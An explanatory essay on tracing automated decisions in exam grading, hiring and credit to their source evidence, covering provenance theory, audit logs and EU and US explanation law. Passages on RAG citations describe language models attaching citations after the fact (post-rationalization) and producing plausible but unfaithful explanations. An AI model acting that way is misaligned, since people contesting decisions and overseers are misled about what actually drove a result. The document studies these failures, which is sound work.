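# Tracing automated decisions to their source evidence

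## What does it mean to trace a decision to its evidence?

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a case and produces a result that matters to somebody, such as a grade, a ranking or an approval. It may decide alone or make a recommendation to a person, such as an official or a recruiter, who makes the final decision. The software may be a checklist that a programmer wrote or a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Tracing a decision to its evidence means identifying which pieces of information the result came from. "Came from" has several meanings, and a different meaning can lead to different documents.

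Since December 2023, the Texas Education Agency has used an automated engine to grade written answers on the state's school tests, known as STAAR, while people review a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in spring 2024. People did all the rescoring, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The engine had given the original grade in 58% of those cases and a person in the other 42%. Calculating error rates from that split would require knowing how many of the contested answers the engine and people had each graded originally. A student whose score goes up learns that the first grade was wrong, but not which sentence of her essay led to the lower grade.

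Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 over evidence that applicants never see. The company sells software that ranks candidates, and Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among its customers. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that the software scores people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", partly from social media profiles, location data and internet activity that applicants did not submit and have no chance to correct. Eightfold disputes that the law in question, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that lets employers analyse consumer-provided information for their own internal use.

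Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 with lending in mind, and the complaint about credit decisions is the oldest of those covered here. Lenders rely on reports about an applicant's debts from agencies such as TransUnion and Equifax. The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* cite the bill's Senate sponsor, William Proxmire, who described one retail credit company that held files on 45 million people, with notes on drinking and marital trouble gathered largely from neighbours. According to a Senate report of the time, people cannot respond to what is in a credit report if they do not know it caused their rejection. The debate in Congress already included talk of "a stolid and unthinking machine" that could ruin a person's name.

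### The case file and the training data

A student who asks what her grade was based on could mean the essay she handed in, which is the evidence in her case, or the data used to train the engine that scored it. For the training data, the Texas agency gathered thousands of answers that people had already scored, and it programmed the engine to assign the scores a person would, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

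In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the training data from the answer being scored in their own system, AnalyticScore. The training set is a list of pairs (r₁, s₁), …, (rₙ, sₙ), where each r is a student's answer and each s is the score a person gave it. After training, the system receives a new answer r and has to predict its score s. Only the new r contains what this student did well or badly. Menchaca reports that Texas officials stress that their engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, so a classmate's essay from the same spring should have no effect on a student's grade. A stranger's essay in the training set may well have affected the grade, but only by shaping the engine in advance.

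The line is harder to draw in hiring. The plaintiffs quote Eightfold's marketing, which describes a model that incorporates more than 1.5 billion data points and the profiles of more than a billion people. Nearly all of that data concerns other people, but some of it may concern the applicant.

In tracing, a source is a separately identifiable item that the system received for the case, such as a whole document, a passage, or a single sentence of an essay. Tracing a prediction to individual training examples is a separate problem with its own methods. The provenance of a result is the set of sources, steps and software versions that produced it. A provenance record stores this information for one decision. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back through its steps to identified sources.

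Other writers define these terms differently. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents, which plan and use tools over many steps. In that survey, traceability means that someone can inspect the recorded items, while provenance also models how the items relate to one another. Kim and colleagues set a higher standard, calling a scoring system traceable only if each part performs one well-defined step of reasoning from evidence, on clearly specified inputs, so a folder of logs would not qualify. Attribution is the loosest term in the field and covers any assignment of credit for an output to particular sources, however good or bad the method.

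### Available, cited, supporting, influential

A source can relate to a decision in four ways. It was *available* if the system received it. The system *cited* it if the output names it. It *supports* the decision if its content justifies the decision, whether or not the system used it. It *influenced* the decision if its presence changed what the system decided.

The obvious way to check whether a source influenced a decision is the removal test, which runs the system again without that source. If the decision changes, the source influenced it. An unchanged decision is harder to interpret, because another source may have taken the missing one's place.

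An invented case shows how the relations differ. A screening system handles applications for a job that requires Spanish. It has four documents about one applicant, recommends her for interview, and prints the reason "fluent in Spanish, see cover letter". The cover letter mentions a holiday in Madrid but not her Spanish. Her language certificate does prove fluency, but the system would have recommended her without it. A list of club memberships lifted her over the cut-off because it included a golf club, and golfers were common among the past hires in the training data. The fourth document, a form with her postal address, had no effect.

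| Document | Available | Cited | Supports the decision | Influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address form | yes | no | no | no |
| Cover letter | yes | yes | no | no |
| Language certificate | yes | no | yes | no |
| Club list | yes | no | no | yes |

Availability is the only property that every row in this table has, but a citation does not require it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that language models with no way of looking things up, including early versions of ChatGPT, commonly invented titles and produced broken links. Support does not require availability either, in a loose sense. A glowing reference that the applicant left in a drawer would justify the interview, though it is not a source in the case because the system never received it. Influence does require availability, because a document that was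 absent cannot change a decision by its presence.

An applicant may care about different ones of these relations, depending on what she wants to do next. She should look at the certificate if she wants to know whether the recommendation was deserved, but it won't help her find out whether the system favours golfers. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. They write that a software tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They add that quite different runs of an agent can leave the same pattern of claims and supporting evidence, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did from the support alone.

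The mix-up is easiest to make with citations, because a citation looks like a statement about origin. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with references. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany. Suppose it answers "Berlin" and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then attached a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way, so checking the cited page against the sentence can't show which happened. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same possibility, a citation that is correct but had no causal part in the answer.

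Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. They gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another of the five passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead of the Ledger article, which was still among the passages and still supported the answer.

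The four words changed the citation but not the answer, so a question about whether a source had influence must specify which output is meant. The experiment also doesn't show whether the original answer came from the Ledger article, because the article stayed among the passages throughout and the model could have learned the name in training.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a decision, whether it comes from the system itself or from a second program, can be good in two ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In the interview example, the printed reason is plausible to someone who hasn't read the cover letter. "She belongs to a golf club" is close to faithful, but no employer would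 want to give that as the reason.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example that is plausible but has no guarantee of being faithful. Developers train an extra component on explanations that people wrote, so that it produces similar text. The component learns to produce what a person would have written, but nothing ensures that its text reflects what the model computed. Kim and colleagues make a similar complaint about exam scoring, where one popular approach is to prompt a language model to explain the score. They argue that these explanations often fail to reflect how the model reached the score.

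A convincing but false explanation of a decision can do more harm than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction, with legal consequences for the defendant.

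Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right, or measuring whether it helps them, cannot show whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. To show that a helpful explanation can be unfaithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in the input to show what mattered. The tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible and distrust it when it looked odd, and their own decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat any claim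 that a model explains itself as something to verify, including when the explanation comes from built-in weights, the numbers a system itself uses in computing a decision.

The word "faithful" has a narrower use in the literature on citations, and the two are easy to confuse. For Wallat and colleagues a citation of a document for a statement is faithful only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the document is among those the model retrieved
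- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal impact on the statement

Under that definition, a system that honestly cited the club list would not be citing faithfully, because golf doesn't support a claim about Spanish. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition would count the citation as faithful, and it is better for tracing decisions because someone who suspects that a system decided on bad grounds needs an account that can include them.

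Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kinds of input, than keep using counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful. This seems right for a large neural network. But some systems are small enough to describe completely without losing information, and even then it can be unclear what drove a decision.

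### An application with three documents

Take an application of the sort that a lender or a landlord handles. The applicant sends in a payslip (P), a letter from her employer (L) and a bank statement (B). The system approves an application if the documents show both income and savings. Either the payslip or the letter is enough to show income, and the bank statement shows savings. With each letter standing for "this document is in the file", the whole rule is

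approve = (P or L) and B

All three documents are in the file, and the system approves.

This case involves no training data and no hidden step. All three documents were available, and each supports some part of the approval. The applicant asks which document drove it. One could remove the documents one at a time and watch the result, look for the smallest group of documents that would have been enough, or divide credit for the approval among the three. These are all reasonable readings of her question, and they give different answers.

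## What does a provenance record guarantee?

The theory of exact tracing comes from databases. A database stores information in tables, and a query combines their rows using a few operations with fixed definitions, such as matching rows that share a name. Software can therefore label each row, carry the labels through the query, and show which rows each result came from.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain this with the database of a travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and one of the results is BayTours, 415-1200. BayTours has one row in the agency table (t₁) and two boat tours in the tour table (t₅ and t₆). Its place in the results has three kinds of provenance:

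- *Where-provenance* is the place from which the query copied a value. It copied the phone number from the phone column of t₁.
- *Why-provenance* is the collection of groups of rows that are each enough to produce the result. Here the groups are {t₁, t₅} and {t₁, t₆}, since a single boat tour would have put BayTours on the list.
- *How-provenance* also shows how the query combined the rows, as a formula: t₁t₅ + t₁t₆.

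Buneman, Khanna and Tan separated "where" from "why" in *Why and Where* (2001). Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added "how".

Where-provenance suits values that a system copies, such as a salary figure in a decision letter. It does little to explain an approval, which is not copied from the applicant's documents. Where-provenance can also be arbitrary. Agency names appear in both tables of the travel portal, and Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same results but differ in where-provenance, because one copies the name from the agency table and the other from the tour table.

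### The three documents as a formula

In how-provenance, each result has a formula whose variables stand for sources. A product means that the query used sources together, and a sum means that they were alternatives. In an example from Green and colleagues, one result has the formula 2s² + rs, which means that the query reached it in three ways, two using row s twice and one using r and s together. Another result of the same query has the formula 2r² + rs. A plain list of contributing rows would be {r, s} for both. But if r turns out to be wrong, only the first result still holds, because it can be derived from s alone.

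The application with a payslip (P), an employer's letter (L) and a bank statement (B) has a formula of the same kind. The rule was "(P or L) and B". Writing "or" as a sum and "and" as a product gives

(P + L) × B = PB + LB

The system can approve based on either the payslip and the bank statement or the letter and the bank statement. Substituting 1 in the formula for each document in the file and 0 for each missing one gives the number of ways that remain. With all three documents, the count is 1 + 1 = 2. Without the payslip, it is 0 + 1 = 1, so the system still approves. Without the bank statement, it is 0, so it does not. The formula gives the outcome of every removal test on this file without running the system again.

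It can also handle doubtful documents. Suppose the payslip, letter and bank statement are independently genuine with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. At least one proof of income is genuine with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, so the file contains genuine proof of both income and savings with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. Plus must mean "at least one of these" here, since adding the probabilities of PB and LB would give more than 1. Green and colleagues prove that the formula can be worked out once and the meanings of plus and times chosen afterwards, provided the two operations form a commutative semiring, which means they obey the familiar laws of arithmetic apart from subtraction.

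Simpler records lose the alternatives. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) gives an example of the same form, x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, which becomes x₁x₂x₃ under *lineage*, the plain list of everything that contributed. The lineage of the approval is likewise {P, L, B}, the same as it would be if the rule required all three documents. An applicant who saw only that list couldn't tell whether she needed the letter.

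The formula depends on how the programmer wrote the rule. If the programmer added a redundant clause, "or (P and L and B)", every applicant would get the same decision, but the formula would gain a third term, PLB. Cheney and colleagues report that the *minimal* groups, the sufficient sets from which no source can be dropped, are the same for all equivalent queries of the standard kind. Here the minimal groups are {P, B} and {L, B}, with or without the redundant clause.

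Rules with exceptions need more than sums and products. For example, a lender might approve an application unless a fraud register contains an entry about the applicant. *ProvSQL* (2025), a database system that tracks provenance, handles exceptions with a form of subtraction, which in yes-or-no logic means "a and not b". The approval then depends partly on the absence of a fraud entry, which a list of the documents in the file would not show.

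An execution trace, a log of the steps a program took, can differ from the formula. Many programming languages evaluate "P or L" from left to right and stop as soon as they have the answer. Such a program reads the payslip, skips the letter, and reads the bank statement, so its trace contains only P and B, which corresponds to the single term PB. If the programmer had put the letter first, the trace would contain L and B instead, with the same decision for every applicant. *Provenance Traces* (2008) discusses how to extract formulas of this kind from the trace of a database query, but this extraction can't recover LB if the program never read the letter. The system may therefore not have read an applicant's letter even though the letter would have been enough in place of the payslip.

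### The record of one decision

Few decision systems are database queries, so engineers use a more general format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three basic kinds of item. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a decision. An *activity* is something that happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with responsibility for an activity. A PROV record of the approval could contain:

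- **Entities:** the payslip, the letter, the bank statement, version 3 of the approval rule, the findings "income shown" and "savings shown", and the approval
- **Activities:** an income check, a savings check and a final step that combines the two findings
- **Agents:** the lender and its software

Links connect these items. The income check *used* the payslip and the rule. The finding "income shown" *was generated by* the income check and *was derived from* the payslip. The savings check and its finding are linked to the bank statement in the same way, and the final step used both findings to generate the approval. Following the links back from the approval leads to the payslip and the bank statement. The letter is in the record, but no link connects it to the approval because the program stopped before reading it.

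An engineer could also have recorded the whole decision as one activity that received the file, which would link the approval to all three documents in the same way. Both records would be accurate, but the applicant would get a different answer from each.

In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) generate explanations from records like these. The decision system logs its data as it runs. Their software fills templates with the logged data to build a provenance graph, then runs a stored query to find the items an explanation needs, such as a credit score and the agency that supplied it. It inserts these values into a sentence plan, which a language generator turns into text for the applicant or a call-centre worker. They chose this older technique over generative AI because a legally required explanation must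 not mislead, and generative models sometimes produce false statements.

Huynh and colleagues built simulated versions of two services, credit-card applications and the allocation of school places, with advice from a credit agency and an education authority. Engineers needed as little as two hours per explanatory sentence. From one sample sentence, an applicant learns that the scoring system uses the information in her application and a credit score from an agency. This is useful if she wants to correct the score, but the sentence would be true whether the score led to a rejection or made no difference to the decision.

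### Links by construction and links by judgement

Some systems discard any output that lacks a link to a source. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, which takes a doctor's description of a patient, searches the medical literature and suggests what to do. It excludes any recommendation that doesn't link to at least one extracted claim, and each claim must link to at least one paper. On average over 150 cases, it narrowed 576 papers to 53, then to 7 claims and 3 recommendations, so a doctor can follow a short path from advice to publication.

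SCEPTER's design guarantees a path from each recommendation to its source evidence. Whether that path is correct depends on a language model, which extracts the claims from the papers' abstracts, scores their relevance and writes the recommendations. Bâra and Oprea instruct the model to use only what the abstract states and no outside knowledge. The model could still misread an abstract, or recommend a treatment it learned in training and then cite an abstract to justify it, without leaving a gap in the path.

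Wang and colleagues clarify this difference for language-model agents. They represent a run as a graph with nine types of link and explain how one could establish each type.

| Link | What it records | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software gave an item to a step | Log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Log if the store keeps versions, otherwise inference |
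| Trigger | An event caused a step to happen at all | Log if the software starts the step on that event, otherwise a rerun |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without the item | A rerun with the item removed or changed, or tracking of information flow |
| Derive | The content of one item is a transformation of another's | Comparison of contents, or the agent's own report |
| Support | The content of an item justifies a claim or step | A reader's or model's judgement, or the agent's own report |
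| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | A reader's or model's judgement, or the agent's own report |
| Invalidate | A later item makes an earlier one unusable | A reader's or model's judgement, or the agent's own report |

PROV already has Use, Generate and Derive, and weaker versions of four others. Only Support and Contradict are entirely new, because PROV records how things came about and does not compare their contents.

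For tracing decisions, the important distinction is between Use and Depend-on. A step may use ten passages but depend on only one of them, and the log lists all ten without identifying that one. According to Wang and colleagues, people evaluating citations often mistakenly report Use as Support. They rate an agent's own reports, including the citations it writes, as the weakest kind of evidence for a link. A model's written reasoning is equally weak evidence, because it is also the model's own output and may omit a passage the model relied on.

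### A complete record can be false

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) says a record must preserve enough for someone who was not present to explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. Brandes draws ten questions from these four uses. A record must show what someone claimed, why the matter was open, what material the decision used, who decided, and under which rule. It must also show what status resulted and for how long, what that status does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, whether anyone can derive the status again, and where to object. The three-document approval would hardly need such a record, because Brandes reserves it for matters that an agreed rule can't settle mechanically. It would need one if an official had to judge whether last year's payslip still shows income.

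Having a field for each answer achieves little. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect, and checked them against a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a record must have. The schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required property and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three stricter checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects.

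Real records have similar gaps. Brandes used a language model to grade 25 explanations that online platforms had filed in a public database under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and checked the model's grades. Eighteen of the explanations had no free text saying why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case.

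Two more of the invented records show that a record can be true when the decision is wrong, and that a false record can look sound. In one, Brandes rewrote a disagreement between reviewers as a unanimous vote. The record passed all the checks, and a reader would have found it clear and specific. Only the reviewers' own log, which the decision-maker did not write, could have exposed it. In the other, a system had applied a rule about changes made after a clinical trial began to a change made before it began. That record was truthful and included both dates, so anyone who applied the rule again would find the mistake. Brandes calls this record sufficient even though the decision was wrong. This seems the right standard for someone who wants to appeal, since she needs a true account of the decision more than a polished one.

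### Hash chains and signatures

Cryptography can protect a record from later changes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash, and even a one-letter change to the file gives a different string. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every hash from entry 40 onward. A lender that holds the only copy of its log can do that, so the protection works only if someone outside the lender regularly receives the latest hash. A digital signature also identifies the writer. The lender computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text.

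These methods protect whatever the lender wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose a faulty program reads the payslip but logs that the income check used the letter. The lender signs the false entry, and the signature remains valid. Or suppose the program consulted a fourth document and never logged it. The chain has no gap, because the missing entry was never part of it. Brandes relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing was left out.

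Even protection against edits is rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or signing in the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they compared. Without these protections, someone who reads a trace has to trust whoever stored it.

### Authenticating a state inside the model

The logs described so far stop at the edge of the model. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tries to record what happened inside. He trained small networks on an arithmetic task with four inputs a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15. Writing "mod 16" for the remainder after division by 16, the networks had to compute

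z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Belay built the networks so that nothing could bypass the intermediate values. The part that computes z₃ receives only z₂ and d, and the part that gives the answer receives only z₃.

The arithmetic allows two internal paths to the same answer. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, the network computes z₂ = 4, then z₃ = 5, and outputs 5. Belay ran the network again and replaced the 4 with 12. This changed z₃ to 13, but the output was still 5 because 13 mod 8 is 5.

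During each run, monitoring code recorded the intermediate values and attached an HMAC, a short tag computed from the record and a secret key, which lets a verifier with the same key check that nobody changed the record. The verified value of z₂ then influenced the wording of short reports about the calculation. Each report had 24 places where the generator chose among eight interchangeable words, and each value of z₂ made a different set of four slightly more likely. A detector used eight reports from a run to find which of the 16 possible values fitted best. It succeeded on all 128 pairs of runs in a public test and all 128 in a sealed one, both for a simple feed-forward network and for a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

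The experiment connects an internal state to a later text, but the evidence of influence comes from intervention, not from the tags. Belay established that z₂ influences z₃ by changing z₂ and observing the predicted change in z₃. The tag records only the value z₂ had in a particular run. The matched pairs were designed so that changing z₂ left the answer the same, and separate interventions showed that z₂ could change the answer too.

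The value of z₂ also cannot be traced to a particular input. Because 256 combinations of a, b and c give z₂ = 4, the value alone does not show how much each input contributed. Similarly, an applicant who learned that the model had passed through a certain state on the way to its decision would still not know which document caused that state.

Ordinary networks are a harder case because they have no built-in labelled intermediate values. Belay trained three transformers on the answers alone, and all three learned to answer perfectly. In one of them, he looked for z₂ at 20 places using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from a network's internal activity. The best probe was right 23.8% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. That fell short of the standard he had set, so he had no state to authenticate. Belay notes that the network may hold the information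 in a form his probes could not detect.

The method also assumes that the monitoring code, the verifier and the secret key are trustworthy. If someone can store a separate record, Belay describes an authenticated file as simpler and stronger than a pattern in the wording.

### What belongs on the list

A good record also lets someone replay the calculation and compare results. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, did this for a linear regression, a model that fits a straight line to data. Using their saved record of the data, preparation steps and final formula, they removed the empty entries, rescaled the input variable and fitted the line in Excel, and got the same formula. They write that one can't simulate a black-box model's behaviour this way. Someone with a neural network's saved weights can still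 rerun it and get the same output, but that won't bring her any closer to understanding the network.

A provenance record can therefore guarantee four things, each under certain conditions:

- **Identity.** The record can show which documents and which versions of the rule, model and software went into the decision. If it contains a hash of each document, the applicant can check that the payslip on file is the one she sent.
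- **Integrity.** Hash chains and signatures can show that nobody altered the record afterwards, provided that the keys stayed secret and an outsider holds a recent hash.
- **Completeness of inputs.** The record can list everything the system received, but only if every input had to pass through a recorder that the system could not bypass. A second log, kept by somebody else, helps to check this.
- **Replay.** The record can let others reproduce the decision if it includes the inputs, the exact model and software, and any random numbers that the system drew.

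The list leaves out influence inside a learned model because testing for influence means removing a document and running the model again, and a record describes only the run that took place. For the three-document rule, the formula PB + LB is enough to work out the result of any other run, since the whole rule fits on one line and "and" and "or" have fixed meanings. A neural network that reads the same file turns the documents into numbers and mixes them through millions or billions of multiplications and additions. A perfect log of those operations would connect all three documents to the approval, but the connections would be the same whether the letter had decided the case or changed nothing.

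## What does the law require to be traceable?

Laws on automated decisions impose three different duties. An organisation may have to keep logs of what its system did, tell a person the main reasons for a decision about her, or let her contest it. A log is a provenance record, and it can serve its legal purpose without explaining any single decision. An organisation with a duty to give reasons may be allowed to give any plausible reason, or it may have to give a faithful one. A law can grant a right to contest a decision without mentioning evidence, but someone who doesn't know why a system refused her will find that right hard to use.

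### Logs under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, grading students and scoring people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, such as an employer, school or bank, which uses it.

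Providers must build high-risk systems to record events automatically. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives three purposes for these logs. They should help identify situations in which a system becomes risky or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The list does not include explaining a decision to the person it affects.

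The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Logs from hiring systems need only allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". This wording leaves open whether a log has to list the documents the system read about each applicant.

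activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to the deployer to describe what the system can do to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". These duties amount to keeping a record, and none of these articles entitles an applicant to a reason for the decision, whether merely plausible or faithful to how the system reached it.

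For Annex III systems, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that falls outside the Act, if the first copy went on sale before the deadline and the design has stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

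### Reasons under European law

Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on the output of an Annex III system significantly affects her and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The accompanying recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the system's output, so the right can cover cases where an official makes the final decision.

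The wording of Article 86 does not settle whether the explanation has to be faithful. An explanation that misstated the system's role would clearly fail, but "main elements of the decision" could mean either the grounds the deployer puts forward or the factors that influenced the score. The deployer may not know those factors, because it depends on the provider for information about the system. The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) finds Article 86 structurally weak on enforceability and accountability.

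Article 86 is outside the chapter that the 2026 regulation postponed, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are inside that chapter, so an applicant who invoked Article 86 today would be relying on a category whose defining rules do not apply until December 2027.

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has done more so far. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes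 to the GDPR, including Article 22, in a separate bill. Regulation 2026/1744 did not enact them, and the rulings below interpret the text as it stood before that proposal.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that too low a score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The ruling closed most of the gap left by the word "solely" in Article 22, which had seemed to offer lenders an easy way out because the agency could say that it only supplied a number and the bank could say that its staff decided. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition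 in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that can explain. A bank that receives only a score cannot tell an applicant how the agency calculated it. By the same logic, a company that sells rankings of job applicants could itself owe those applicants an explanation if employers rely heavily on its rankings.

### "Actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, made her credit look very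 good. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information contradicted the profiling that had led to the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a faithful explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If Dun & Bradstreet had shown her a different profile from the one behind the refusal, it had to explain how it reached the latter. She also had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes a little further and adds "how they have been used". A list of inputs would show which data the company used, but not how it used them.

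The court also ruled that a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the process, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender gives this kind of explanation, based on a removal test, when it tells an applicant, "Without the bank statement we would have refused you."

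Simplifying an explanation to make it concise also makes it less faithful, because it will then be wrong for some inputs. The court said that complexity does not excuse a company from the duty to explain, but it did not say how inaccurate a short explanation may be.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. So this duty also requires faithful reasons, but they can be short. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted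 against the applicant.

Even an honest lender has a choice about which factors to name. For systems that award points, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose that she got 10 points for income and 20 for time at her address:

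| | Income | Time at address |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 10 | 20 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 18 | 22 |
| Average of all applicants | 19 | 35 |

The main reason is income if she is compared with people who only just passed, because she is 8 points short on income and 2 on her address. If she is compared with everyone, she is 9 points short on income and 15 on her address, which makes her address the main reason. Both answers come from her real points and satisfy the commentary.

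In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in guidance that lenders cannot excuse vague or missing reasons by saying their models are complex. In further guidance in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest item on the regulation's sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. The guidance interpreted existing duties, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B if the bureau withdrew it.

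### Contesting a decision and trade secrets

Where the GDPR allows automated decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice said the main purpose of giving people information about a decision's logic is to help them use these rights. It wrote that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it do not get the full protection these rights should give them.

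The Vienna court wanted CK to be able to check the explanation as well as read it. Its expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the formula
- the value it assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value

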